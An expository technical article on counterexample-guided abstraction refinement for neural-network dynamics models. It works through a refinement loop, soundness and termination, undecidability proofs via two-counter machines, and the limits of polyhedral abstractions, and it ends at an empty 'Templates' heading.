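# Termination and State Growth in Counterexample-Guided Refinement of Neural Dynamics Models

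## How the refinement loop works on a neural dynamics model

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for proving that a system never enters a bad state. It starts from a coarse, finite model of the system, searches that model exhaustively, and adds detail only where the search raises a false alarm. Engineers used it on finite-state systems such as digital circuits, and then on C programs. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) extended it to systems that mix discrete modes with continuous variables and so have infinitely many states. Physical processes modeled or controlled by neural networks also have infinitely many states, and the 2003 loop applies to them almost unchanged.

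A neural dynamics model is a system that uses a neural network to determine its next state or rate of change. The network may define all of the dynamics or act as the controller of a known plant (the process being controlled). The reachability problem is to decide whether any run from a given initial set ever enters a given bad set. Simulation can find such a run but can never rule one out, because the initial set usually contains infinitely many states and the runs never end.

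### The models

Four kinds of model fall under the definition:

- An iterated feedforward map applies one network N over and over: xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ).
- A recurrent network updates an internal memory h, usually with a fresh input at each step: hₖ₊₁ = N(hₖ, inputₖ).
- A neural differential equation uses the network as a velocity: dx/dt = N(x).
- A neural controller with a plant P reads the state, computes a control value u = N(xₖ), and the plant then moves to xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, u).

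These kinds of model are closely related. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, point out that if the plant outputs the control value unchanged, P(x, u) = u, the controlled system becomes an iterated map. They also describe a recurrent network as, conceptually, a control system without a plant. The differential equation is less closely related because its time is continuous. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) describes one use for networks in that role. A training procedure fits a network to the dynamics of a known nonlinear system, and a certifier then checks that the result over-approximates the original system. A failed check produces new training samples, whereas the loop described below splits cells after a failure.

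Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), so N is linear on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. Clarke and colleagues wrote their version of the refinement loop for hybrid automata, which have finitely many locations, a separate differential equation in each, and guarded jumps between them.

### Concrete system and abstraction

The definitions in Clarke and colleagues apply to any transition system, which has a set of states S, possibly infinite, a set S₀ of initial states, and a set E of transitions. A transition is a pair (s, s′) such that the system can move from s to s′ in one step. A path is a finite sequence of states that begins in S₀ and follows transitions. The system is safe with respect to a set B of bad states if no path from S₀ reaches B. For an iterated map f, the transitions are the pairs (x, f(x)). For a differential equation,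 each transition covers an interval of time, and the analyst must make sure that the system does not enter B during that interval.

An abstraction function α maps each concrete state to one of finitely many abstract states, or cells. A cell is initial if it contains an initial state and bad if it contains a bad one. The abstraction must include a transition from one cell to another whenever some state in the first has a successor in the second. It may also include transitions that match none in the concrete system. A path of cells from an initial cell to a bad cell is an abstract counterexample, and it is spurious if no concrete path runs through the same cells in the same order.

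### The loop

The pseudocode below condenses the version for infinite-state systems. It assumes the initial and bad sets are each made up of whole cells. succ(S) is the set of all one-step successors of states in S.

```
partition the state space into cells and compute their transitions
repeat:
    search for a path cell_0, ..., cell_m from an initial to a bad cell
    if there is none: stop with "safe"

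S_0 := cell_0;  k := 0
    while S_k is non-empty and k < m:
        k := k + 1
        S_k := succ(S_(k-1)) ∩ cell_k
    if S_k is non-empty: stop with "unsafe"

    for l = 1, ..., k-1:
        if S_l ≠ cell_l:
            split cell_l into S_l and the rest
            delete the transition from S_(l-1) to the rest
    delete the transition from S_(k-1) to cell_k
```

The initial partition of a hybrid automaton follows almost directly from its locations, with one cell per location and the initial states set apart. A neural map has no locations, so the analyst has to choose a grid. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) divide each coordinate into equal intervals. To find a cell's transitions, they enclose its image under f in an axis-aligned box and add a transition to every cell the box touches.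 A polytope fits more tightly but takes more computation. Sampling points from the cell adds no false transitions, but it can miss a real one, so it supports only a statistical guarantee.

The search for a path is ordinary model checking on a finite graph. Validation, the inner while loop, handles the continuous dynamics. It starts with the whole initial cell, computes the set of states reachable in one step, keeps only those in the next cell on the path, and repeats. If the set becomes empty at some step k, no concrete run can follow the path that far and the counterexample is spurious. For ReLU networks this computation can be exact in principle because, as Schilling and Zimmermann note, the image of a polyhedron under such a network is a finite union of polyhedra. It is rarely exact for differential equations, and Clarke and colleagues describe computing successor sets as usually the most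 computationally demanding step. They therefore try a fast, coarse method first and use a tighter one only if the first fails to refute the path.

Refinement uses the results of validation to split each cell on the path into the part the run could have reached and the part it could not. The loop then deletes the transition at which the reachable set became empty. Peper and colleagues apply the same recursion to discrete-time maps, including a simulated car on a hill controlled by a neural policy. Their refinement also stops when it reaches a preset limit.

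### One map, three cells

The map f(x) = ReLU(1.5 − x) + 8·ReLU(x − 1.5) on the non-negative numbers is a network with two hidden neurons. It sends x to 1.5 − x below 1.5 and rises with slope 8 above 1.5. Let A be both the initial set and the first cell, and let C be the bad set.

| Cell | States | Image under f | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ≤ x < 1 | above 0.5, up to 1.5 | A, B |
| B | 1 ≤ x < 2 | from 0 to just under 4 | A, B, C |
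| C | x ≥ 2 | 4 and above | C |

Model checking finds the path A → B → C. Validation starts with S₀ = [0, 1). The image of S₀ intersects B in S₁ = [1, 1.5]. The image of S₁ is [0, 0.5], which does not intersect C, so S₂ is empty and the path is spurious.

Both transitions on this path are real, since some states in A move to B and the states in B from 1.75 upward move to C. But the states of B that can be reached from A are different from those that move to C, and the abstraction doesn't distinguish them. Deleting a transition would not be enough, so the loop has to split B into B₁ = [1, 1.5] and B₂ = (1.5, 2). It then deletes A → B₂, because nothing in A reaches B₂, and B₁ → C, because the validation has just refuted it.

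That ends the iteration, but the loop continues. The two halves of B inherit its other transitions, including the one from B to itself, which now yields B₁ → B₂. Model checking therefore returns a new path, A → B₁ → B₂ → C. Removing one counterexample can create another, as Clarke and colleagues also observed in their car-steering example. The image of B₁ misses B₂, so the loop deletes B₁ → B₂. The abstraction can now reach only A and B₁ from A, and the loop stops with "safe". A direct check confirms this result, since f maps the interval [0, 1.5] onto itself. The dangerous states above 1.75 never needed examining more closely, because no run from A reaches them.

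### False alarms from the network itself

With a neural controller, a path can be spurious even though the plant permits every step of it. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, studies ReLU policies that choose one action from a finite list. Its validation procedure first ignores the policy and looks for a run that the plant could follow, then evaluates the network at each state of that run. If the network picks a different action at some state s from the one on the abstract path, the abstract transition exists only because the network picks the required action at another state in the same cell, called a witness.

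The ideal repair would split the cell along the network's decision boundary. The authors leave describing that boundary precisely to future work and instead split with inequalities on single variables, which separate s either from the witness or from every other state. They also test only one candidate run per iteration. An exact test would need a formula with a copy of the network for every step of the path, and they show that the loop stays complete without this test. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, has since extended the approach to probabilistic systems.

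### Why "safe" carries over and an alarm does not

If the concrete system had a path s₀, s₁, …, sₘ into the bad set, the cells containing those states would form a counterexample in the abstraction. The first cell is initial, the last is bad, and the abstraction has a transition for every concrete step between them. So if exhaustive search finds no counterexample in the abstraction, the concrete system has none of any length.

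The converse does not hold, because an abstract path means only that each step is possible from some point in its cell. In the example above, the run enters B at one point but would have to leave from another.

Extra transitions therefore slow the analysis without making its result incorrect, but a single missing transition can make a "safe" verdict false. Three of the four typical mistakes that Peper and colleagues list are omissions of this kind: cells that fail to cover the state space, transitions left out, and behaviours pruned without a certificate. The fourth is translating the property incorrectly into a statement about cells.

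The asymmetry persists when the loop can only over-approximate succ. An empty over-approximation still refutes a path, so a "safe" result remains trustworthy, but a non-empty one doesn't prove that the path is real. If the tool had computed [0, 2.1] instead of [0, 0.5] as the image of S₁, it would have found S₂ = [2, 2.1] and raised a false alarm. Clarke and colleagues suggest confirming an alarm with an under-approximation, a set that contains only true successors. For a deterministic network, one accurately simulated run that reaches the bad set is enough.

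### Soundness, progress, termination and semi-completeness

A loop is sound if every verdict it returns is correct, but a sound loop may run forever without returning one. Clarke and colleagues prove that both verdicts are correct when successor sets are exact, but prove only "safe" correct when the sets are over-approximations.

Progress means that each iteration removes the counterexample it was given. *The Impact of Alternation* (Iosif and Xu, 2017) describes this as a guarantee that the search will never revisit that counterexample. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) proves the same property for systems that rewrite graphs.

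A refinement loop terminates if it stops after finitely many iterations. A semi-complete loop terminates on every unsafe system but may run forever on a safe one. Iosif and Xu prove that their procedure is semi-complete. König and colleagues show that theirs is too, provided the loop always takes the shortest counterexample first. In their setting, a path is a sequence of rewriting rules, so there are only finitely many paths of each length. Since a refuted path never returns, the loop eventually reaches the shortest real counterexample if there is one. Their implementation loses this guarantee because it relies on a theorem prover to check each path, and the prover may fail to find a proof.

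That counting argument does not apply directly to a loop that splits cells, because every split increases the number of cell sequences of a given length. A simpler remedy is to run a plain search alongside the loop that computes the states reachable in one step, then two, and so on, and checks whether each set intersects the bad set. This works for ReLU networks with polyhedral initial and bad sets, provided the plant also maps polyhedra to finite unions of polyhedra.

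A refinement loop can make progress without terminating, because it can rule out one counterexample after another and still have infinitely many left. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019), which covers properties that compare several runs of a program, says that its basic loop never meets the same counterexample twice, but that this is "not strong enough to guarantee termination". Iosif and Xu report that progress leads to a proof in many practical cases, though not always.

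The refinement loop of Vinzent and colleagues terminates because its state space is finite. The variables are bounded integers, and each refinement separates at least two states that used to share a cell, so n concrete states allow at most n − 1 refinements. This bound does not apply when the state is real-valued. Clarke and colleagues warn of their own method that "termination of the algorithm cannot be guaranteed", both because the concrete system may have infinitely many states and because a finite abstraction that settles the property may not exist.

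## What undecidable reachability implies for the loop

No way of splitting cells can make the refinement loop always stop with a correct verdict on ReLU networks that run without a time limit. Such a loop would decide the reachability problem for these networks, which is undecidable. The warning from Clarke and colleagues is narrower, since it concerns only their own method.

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finitely many steps, and undecidable if no algorithm does. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops and answers "yes" on exactly the instances where the answer is yes, though it may run forever on the others. The standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but undecidable is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Running the program semi-decides it, but Alan Turing proved in 1936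 that no algorithm decides it. If a problem and its complement (the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped) are both semi-decidable, the problem is decidable, because one can run the two algorithms side by side until one of them answers "yes".

The usual way to prove a problem undecidable is a reduction, a procedure that turns any program into an instance of the problem whose answer is yes exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for the problem would then also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so the problem is undecidable. An instance of the reachability problem consists of a network, a plant if there is one, an initial set and a bad set, and "yes" means unsafe.

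### Hybrid automata, piecewise-affine maps and recurrent networks

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at rate 1, and its reachability problem is decidable. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that adding one stopwatch, a variable whose rate can switch between 0 and 1, makes the problem undecidable. The paper also discusses the plain search from the previous section, which can also answer "safe" if it stops when a step reaches nothing new. On some timed automata this search never stops, because the reachable set keeps gaining pieces, even though a different algorithm decides the question. So undecidability means that every method fails on some input, but a particular method can also run forever on a decidable problem.

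Piecewise-affine maps are closer to networks. Such a map divides the space into finitely many polyhedral regions and applies one formula, Ax + b, in each. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability for piecewise affine* (2016) states that reachability for these maps is undecidable in dimension 2 and above, and *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) notes that this holds even on a bounded region of the plane. In dimension 1, decidability is an open problem, even for maps with only two intervals. *Low Dimensional Hybrid Systems* (Asarin, Mysore and colleagues, 2011) shows that reachability for several kinds of two-dimensional hybrid system is as hard as this one-dimensional problem.

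These results do not automatically carry over to networks, because a piecewise-affine map can jump at the border between two regions, while a ReLU network is continuous. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) points out that an earlier undecidability argument for neural agents relied on building the floor function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because the floor function jumps at every integer.

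Proofs for recurrent networks had avoided the problem decades earlier. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) simulated arbitrary programs on a fixed, finite set of neurons whose activation function clips its input to the interval from 0 to 1. It follows that no algorithm can determine whether a given neuron ever takes the value 1. They note that the question is decidable for finite networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, because such networks have finitely many states. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), they estimated that a single network of 1,058 neurons can run any program.

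*Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hyötyniemi, 1996) uses the unclipped ReLU to build a network that runs a program. One neuron for each variable stores its value as an integer, and one neuron for each line has the value 1 while that line is active. Conditional jumps need two extra neurons and take several steps. The network settles into a constant state when the program ends, so no general method can predict whether a network will settle.

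### The counter-machine proof

Schilling and Zimmermann give a version of this argument for a neural controller with a plant, and it is short enough to follow in full. Their starting point is the two-counter machine, a program with k numbered lines and two counters c₀ and c₁ that hold natural numbers. Lines 0 to k − 2 each hold one of three instructions, and line k − 1 holds STOP:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
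- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, or leaves it alone if it is already 0, and moves to the next line.
- JZ(i, ℓ′) jumps to line ℓ′ if counter i is 0 and otherwise moves to the next line.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches STOP.

The network has three inputs and three outputs, which hold the program counter pc (the number of the current line) and the two counters. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. The plant returns the control value unchanged, so the closed loop is an iterated map.

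The network first has to find out which line is active. For each line ℓ it contains a test gadget whose output a is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 at every other integer. Several choices of weights do this, for example

a = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(pc − ℓ) + ReLU(pc − ℓ − 1).

For real values of pc, this function is a tent of height 1 centered at ℓ. It has to be continuous, so it works as a yes-or-no test only because pc is always an integer. The weights are integers and the run starts at (0, 0, 0), so every later state also has integer entries.

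Each line also has an instruction gadget, which takes pc, the two counters and the line's own a. The gadgets for counter 0 can look like this, and those for counter 1 are analogous:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New pc | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | pc + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)·z, where z = ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

If a = 0, all three return their inputs unchanged. If a = 1, the first two increment and decrement the counter, and the ReLU in DEC stops it from going below zero. In the jump gadget, z is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is 0. In that case the new program counter is ℓ + 1 + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) = ℓ′. If the line is active and the counter is positive, z is 0 and the program counter moves to ℓ + 1.

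All k − 1 instruction gadgets work in parallel, and at most one of them is active. When one is active, the sum of their outputs contains the new state once and the old state k − 2 times. The output layer subtracts k − 2 copies of the old state, leaving the new state. On the STOP line no gadget is active, so the sum contains k − 1 copies of the old state, and the same subtraction returns the state unchanged.

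So after t iterations, the network's state equals the machine's configuration after t steps. Let the initial set contain only (0, 0, 0), and let the bad set contain all states with pc = k − 1. The network reaches the bad set if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines.

### Three instructions, step by step

The example machine has the lines 0: INC(0), 1: DEC(1), 2: JZ(1, 0) and 3: STOP. It has k = 4 lines, so three gadgets run in parallel and the output layer subtracts two copies of the old state. The jump on line 2 goes back to line 0, which gives z a weight of 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. States in the table have the form (pc, c₀, c₁).

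| Iteration | Old state | Line 0 gadget | Line 1 gadget | Line 2 gadget | Sum minus two old states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |

In the second iteration, the machine executes a decrement on counter 1, which is already 0, and the ReLU keeps it at 0. In the third, it jumps back because counter 1 is 0. It then repeats the same three lines forever, adding 1 to counter 0 each time. The network never enters the bad set and never visits the same state twice.

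Changing the jump target from 0 to 3 changes only the network's weight on z, from −3 to 0. The third iteration then produces (3, 1, 0), which is a bad state. It is easy to see which of these two networks is safe, but the theorem rules out a method that can decide this for every such network.

### How little the proof needs

The hard instances are small in most respects. Schilling and Zimmermann conclude that reachability stays undecidable even when the networks have integer weights, three inputs and outputs and six hidden layers, there is only one initial state, and the bad set fixes the value of one output. The weights above fit into two hidden layers, one for the tests and one for the instructions, and only the width of the layers grows with the program.

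A single hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs may grow as well. The new network spreads one pass of the six-layer network over seven iterations. It places the old layers side by side in one wide layer, and the output of each becomes the input of the next in the following iteration. A marker with the value 1 moves through seven extra coordinates, and a state counts as bad only when the marker is back in its starting coordinate, so intermediate results cannot be mistaken for bad states.

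Even when the system is deterministic and starts from a single known state, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever reach the bad set, although anyone can compute its run exactly for any finite number of steps. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from uncertainty about the initial state or from the computation needed to handle sets of states. For a single network pass, reachability is decidable but NP-complete, as *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) explains.

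### When unsafety is semi-decidable

Exact simulation semi-decides unsafety when there is one initial state and the weights are rational. The plain search also does so when the initial set is polyhedral and the plant maps each polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class of plants, using automata that read infinite words. They write each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. An automaton reads the digits of a network's inputs and outputs in parallel and accepts exactly when the outputs are correct. If a second automaton describes the plant, composing the two k times yields an automaton for k rounds of the control loop. Checking whether it accepts any word that starts in the initial set and ends in the bad set is a finite computation, so a search over k = 0, 1, 2, … eventually finds every unsafe run. The class includes plants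 that switch between finitely many linear modes, such as models of adaptive cruise control. The initial and bad sets can also be sets that are not polyhedra, such as the natural numbers.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, even a single exact step is a problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that exact questions about such networks lead to constraints whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses. Unsafety can still be semi-decidable if the bad set is open and rational points are dense in the initial set. A search can then simulate a growing number of rational starting points with shrinking error bounds, and it will eventually detect any system that reaches the bad set.

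If the safety problem is undecidable but unsafety is semi-decidable, then safety is not semi-decidable, because semi-decision procedures for both would together decide the problem. So in these cases no algorithm can confirm every safe network. This limits refinement loops in particular, because they build abstractions to prove safe systems safe, and plain search already finds the unsafe ones.

### From the theorem to the loop

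Suppose a refinement loop accepts every ReLU network with rational weights, together with polyhedral initial and bad sets, and suppose it meets three conditions:

1. The abstraction includes every concrete transition, so a "safe" verdict is correct.
2. Every model check terminates. This holds because the abstraction is a finite graph.
3. Validation is exact and takes finite time. An "unsafe" verdict is then correct, and the loop recognizes every spurious path as spurious.

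Constructing the transitions and splitting the cells must also take finite time. For ReLU networks and polyhedral cells, all of this is possible in principle.

Under these conditions, every iteration ends and every verdict is correct. If the loop also finished after finitely many iterations on every input, it would decide reachability, which is impossible, so there must be an input on which it refines forever.

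The argument holds however the loop chooses its splits. Better heuristics, learned predicates or a smarter order of counterexamples can change which inputs the loop fails on, and may well make them rarer in practice, but cannot eliminate them.

Weakening one of the conditions does not help either, because any tool that accepts all these systems will run forever, give up or return a wrong answer on some of them. Missing transitions can make a "safe" verdict wrong, and inexact validation can leave the loop unable to confirm or refute an alarm. A time limit turns an endless run into an "unknown".

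A loop with correct verdicts must fail on infinitely many systems. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those systems would produce a program that decides reachability. No one would know how to fill in the table, but the existence of such a program would contradict the theorem.

Every system on which a semi-complete loop runs forever is safe. No test can correctly predict for every system whether the loop will stop, because such a test would make reachability decidable. One could run the loop whenever the test predicts that it will stop, and answer "safe" otherwise.

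### Why no formula bounds the number of iterations

No computable function of a system's description can bound the number of iterations a semi-complete loop takes when it does stop, because such a bound would make reachability decidable. We could compute the bound B, run the loop for B iterations, and take its verdict if it had stopped by then. If it were still running, it would never stop, and the system would have to be safe, because a semi-complete loop stops on every unsafe system.

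So no such function exists. For any formula, however fast it grows with the number of neurons or the size of the weights, there is an unsafe system on which the loop exceeds it and then stops with a correct answer. The argument needs the bound only for unsafe systems, so the theorem does not rule out a bound for the safe systems that a loop proves safe.

The long runs come from the counter machines. Each network iteration corresponds to one machine step, so the shortest path to the bad set is as long as the machine's run. The longest run among halting machines with k lines grows faster than any computable function of k. A long path does not always require many loop iterations, since the loop can by chance find a path of a million steps in its first iteration. But the argument above counts loop iterations directly, so it still rules out a general bound on them.

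A computable bound can fail to exist even when the network is fixed and only the initial state varies. Bournez and colleagues construct a network for which this happens. It can simulate every program on every input, with both encoded in the initial state.

### Do bounded states help?

Temperatures, speeds and positions have limits, whereas counter 0 in the traced example grows without end. This looks like a weakness of the proof, but a bounded interval has room for infinitely many numbers, and Siegelmann and Sontag used this in 1991. They store the number n as 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which in binary is 0.11…1 with n ones. If q is the stored value:

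- adding 1 replaces q by q/2 + 1/2;
- subtracting 1 replaces q by 2q − 1;
- clipping 2q to the interval from 0 to 1 gives 0 if n = 0 and 1 otherwise.

With this encoding, counter 0 of the example takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always staying below 1. The gap between the encodings of n and n + 1 is 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, so a uniform grid of any fixed width puts all sufficiently large counts into the same cell. To tell n from n + 1, a refinement loop must place a boundary inside that gap.

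Counters are slow, and the 1992 paper by Siegelmann and Sontag replaces them with stacks of binary symbols, which simulate a Turing machine with only a constant number of network steps for each machine step. Each stack is stored as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Adding a symbol divides the number by 4 and puts a new digit in front, and removing one reverses this. Base 2 would not work because, as Bournez and colleagues explain, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number, and the first digit of a binary number changes abruptly, so a continuous function cannot read it. In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, there is a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, so a continuous function can tell them apart. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements the construction, using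 two such stacks to check whether parentheses balance.

The valid encodings, however, form a set with infinitely many holes and zero volume, while the initial sets in verification are usually solid boxes. A network that first moved every point of a box to a valid encoding would have to move them all to the same one, because any continuous map from a box into that set is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead detect invalid points. Their network acts on four numbers between 0 and 1, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Three hold the tape, the machine's state and scratch data. The fourth is a flag that rises when the simulation is about to read a digit other than 1 or 3, and it never falls again. The bad set requires the flag to be 0, so a run from anywhere in the box can reach it only through a genuine computation. Reachability is therefore undecidable even for these narrow networks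 on a bounded domain.

The result of Bournez and colleagues carries over to neural differential equations in dimension 5 only after a particular numerical method replaces the continuous flow with discrete steps. No one yet knows, for any dimension, whether the exact flow of a continuous, piecewise-affine velocity field can simulate a Turing machine. Such flows include those of dx/dt = N(x), where N is a ReLU network. The argument about the loop therefore applies to iterated maps, recurrent networks and discrete-time controllers, but nobody has yet extended it to these differential equations.

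### Do finite machine numbers help?

A better objection to storing counters in fine digits is that computers do not have infinitely many digits. In standard double precision, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁵³. Counting with the 1991 encoding works up to 53, and the next increment rounds to exactly 1. Decrementing the counter then gives 2·1 − 1 = 1, so it is stuck. A machine that counts up to 54, counts back down to 0 and then stops would reach its bad set in exact arithmetic but never in double precision. The base-4 encoding runs out of digits even sooner, since removing a symbol multiplies earlier errors by 4. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) makes the same point about storing whole tapes in single neurons, which "will quickly run into hardware-imposed limits".

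*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) places the recurrent networks it studies at the level of finite automata as long as they have finite precision and perform a fixed number of operations per symbol. A network on a real computer is a finite-state system in this sense, so its reachability is decidable in principle, because a deterministic run must eventually repeat a state. The networks become Turing complete once both restrictions are removed.

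The objection is correct but has little practical value. Three coordinates in double precision have up to 2¹⁹² combined values, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The bound of n − 1 refinements for the loop of Vinzent and colleagues would still hold with this n, but no computer could perform nearly that many. To benefit from the bound, the loop would also have to model the rounding in every operation. Most analyses of neural dynamics treat the weights and states as real numbers, so their results apply to that idealized system. *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the same divide in software verification, where model checkers based on refinement can guarantee completeness for variables with finite domains but not for real-valued ones.

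Bournez and colleagues stress that their simulation requires exact encodings and that they claim nothing similar for nearby points. This dependence on exact digits suggests that we might also avoid undecidability by considering only systems that remain safe under small perturbations.

### What remains open for a trained network

These proofs derive the network's weights from a counter machine's program rather than from training, and the resulting dynamics are of a special kind. In the bounded versions, each step that exposes a new digit stretches distances by a factor of 2 or 4. Bournez and colleagues expect networks that never increase distances to be easier to verify, because they cannot expose hidden digits, but leave this as an open problem, along with the behaviour of trained networks in general. Additional structure helps in some cases. For example, *On Piecewise Affine Reachability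 with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) proves that reachability is decidable, under conditions on the start and target points, for piecewise-affine maps that come from Markov decision processes.

"Trained" is not a mathematical property of this kind, though, because it doesn't limit the weights that a proof could use. Verification tools also usually accept any network in the right file format. So the objection gives a reason to expect fewer hard cases in practice, but it does not restore a guarantee.

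The undecidability theorem concerns methods that must work for infinitely many systems. It has no direct consequence for one fixed network with one initial set and one bad set. That system is either safe or unsafe, so either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer.

The safety of a single system can still be unprovable from a given set of axioms. For example, a counter machine can search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and stop if it finds one. The corresponding network is safe exactly if the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. There is no sign that trained controllers contain anything like this.

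Many systems in the undecidable class are easy to verify, including the three-instruction machine above. Its counter c₀ grows forever, so the network visits infinitely many states, but c₁ stays at 0 and the line number cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Three cells, one for each line number with c₁ = 0 and any c₀ ≥ 0, therefore contain the whole run. None of them is bad, and the network maps each into the next in the cycle. A refinement loop would stop as soon as it found these cells.

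## Whether a finite abstraction that settles the question exists

Clarke and colleagues gave two reasons why their loop may never stop, and one was that a finite abstraction that settles the property may not exist. Read literally, this is never true of a safe system. The remark covers three different questions:

- Does the system have a finite bisimulation quotient, which merges only states with indistinguishable futures? Many simple systems do not.
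- Does any finite abstraction prove this one safety property? If the system is safe, the answer is always yes.
- Can a program write down the cells of such an abstraction and check its transitions? For some safe ReLU networks, no program can.

### Two cells are enough

Suppose the system is safe, and let R be the set of states reachable from the initial set. R contains every initial state and no bad state. Consider an abstraction with two cells, R and its complement. Every successor of a reachable state is reachable, so the abstraction has no transition from R to its complement. Model checking this two-node graph therefore returns "safe".

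The argument assumes only that the system is safe, so it also applies to the counter-machine networks of the previous section. It is useless as a method, because a tool would have to solve the original reachability problem to confirm that R contains no bad state before using it.

An inductive invariant is a set that contains the initial states and that no transition leaves. Any inductive invariant without bad states can replace R in a two-cell proof, and it may have a much simpler shape. For example, the three-instruction machine visits a scattered, infinite set of points, but three simple cells enclose them all.

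Conversely, if a finite abstraction has no counterexample, the cells reachable from the initial ones together form an inductive invariant. Some finite abstraction with polyhedral cells therefore proves safety exactly when some finite union of polyhedra is an invariant that avoids the bad set. If the only invariants that avoid the bad set have other shapes, no such abstraction can prove safety, however many cells it has.

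### A safe system that polyhedra cannot prove safe

Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, builds programs whose reachable states lie along a parabola. A simplified version has two coordinates, t ≥ 0 and y. It starts at (0, 0) and may apply either of two ReLU maps at each step:

- up: (t, y) ↦ (t + 1, y + 2t + 1)
- down: (t, y) ↦ (ReLU(t − 1), y − ReLU(2t − 1))

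The bad states are those with y ≤ −1. Since (t + 1)² = t² + 2t + 1, an up step from (t, t²) leads to the next point on the parabola y = t², and a down step undoes an up step. The system reaches exactly the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, so it is safe.

Suppose a finite abstraction with polyhedral cells proved this. Finitely many polyhedra would cover infinitely many of these points, so one polyhedron would contain infinitely many of them. That polyhedron is unbounded in the direction of t, so it must contain a ray that starts at one of the points. A parabola outgrows every line, so the ray eventually runs far below it.

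Down steps at whole-number values of t preserve the vertical distance to the parabola, so a state far enough below the curve leads to a bad state. For example, if the ray starts at (0, 0) and has slope 3, it contains (4, 12), and the down steps from there lead to (3, 5), (2, 0) and (1, −3). The abstraction has to include these steps, so it has a counterexample. The loop can therefore never finish on this system, no matter how it splits its polyhedra.

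Two cells separated by the parabola y = t² are enough to prove the system safe. The cell y ≥ t² contains the starting point and no bad state, and both maps keep its points inside it.

### Why no language of cells is enough

Curved cells help here, but no fixed way of describing cells works for every safe ReLU network. The argument uses a program that lists every finite collection of cells that can be described by finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. There are infinitely many such collections, but each has a finite description, so the program eventually reaches each one.

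For each collection, the program checks whether the cells cover the state space. It then checks, for each pair of cells, whether the network maps some state of one into the other. The proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to do the second check. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a linear-programming solver can decide whether they have a solution. A network has finitely many activation patterns, so the check always ends.

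If the resulting graph has no path from an initial cell to a bad one, the program stops and returns "safe". It therefore stops on exactly the systems that have a polyhedral abstraction proving them safe.

Schilling and Zimmermann showed that unsafety is semi-decidable for these systems. If every safe system had a polyhedral abstraction, safety would be semi-decidable too, and reachability would therefore be decidable. But reachability is undecidable, so some safe ReLU networks have no such abstraction.

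The argument works for any kind of cell, polyhedral or not, as long as a program can list the candidate abstractions and check each one in finite time. Cells with polynomial borders meet these conditions because the theory of real arithmetic is decidable, so there are also safe networks that no finite abstraction with such cells can prove safe. A language that could express "all reachable states" could describe the two-cell proof for every safe system, but then no program could carry out all the checks.

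A safe system always has a finite abstraction that proves it safe, but the tool's language for describing cells may not be able to express one.

### Templates

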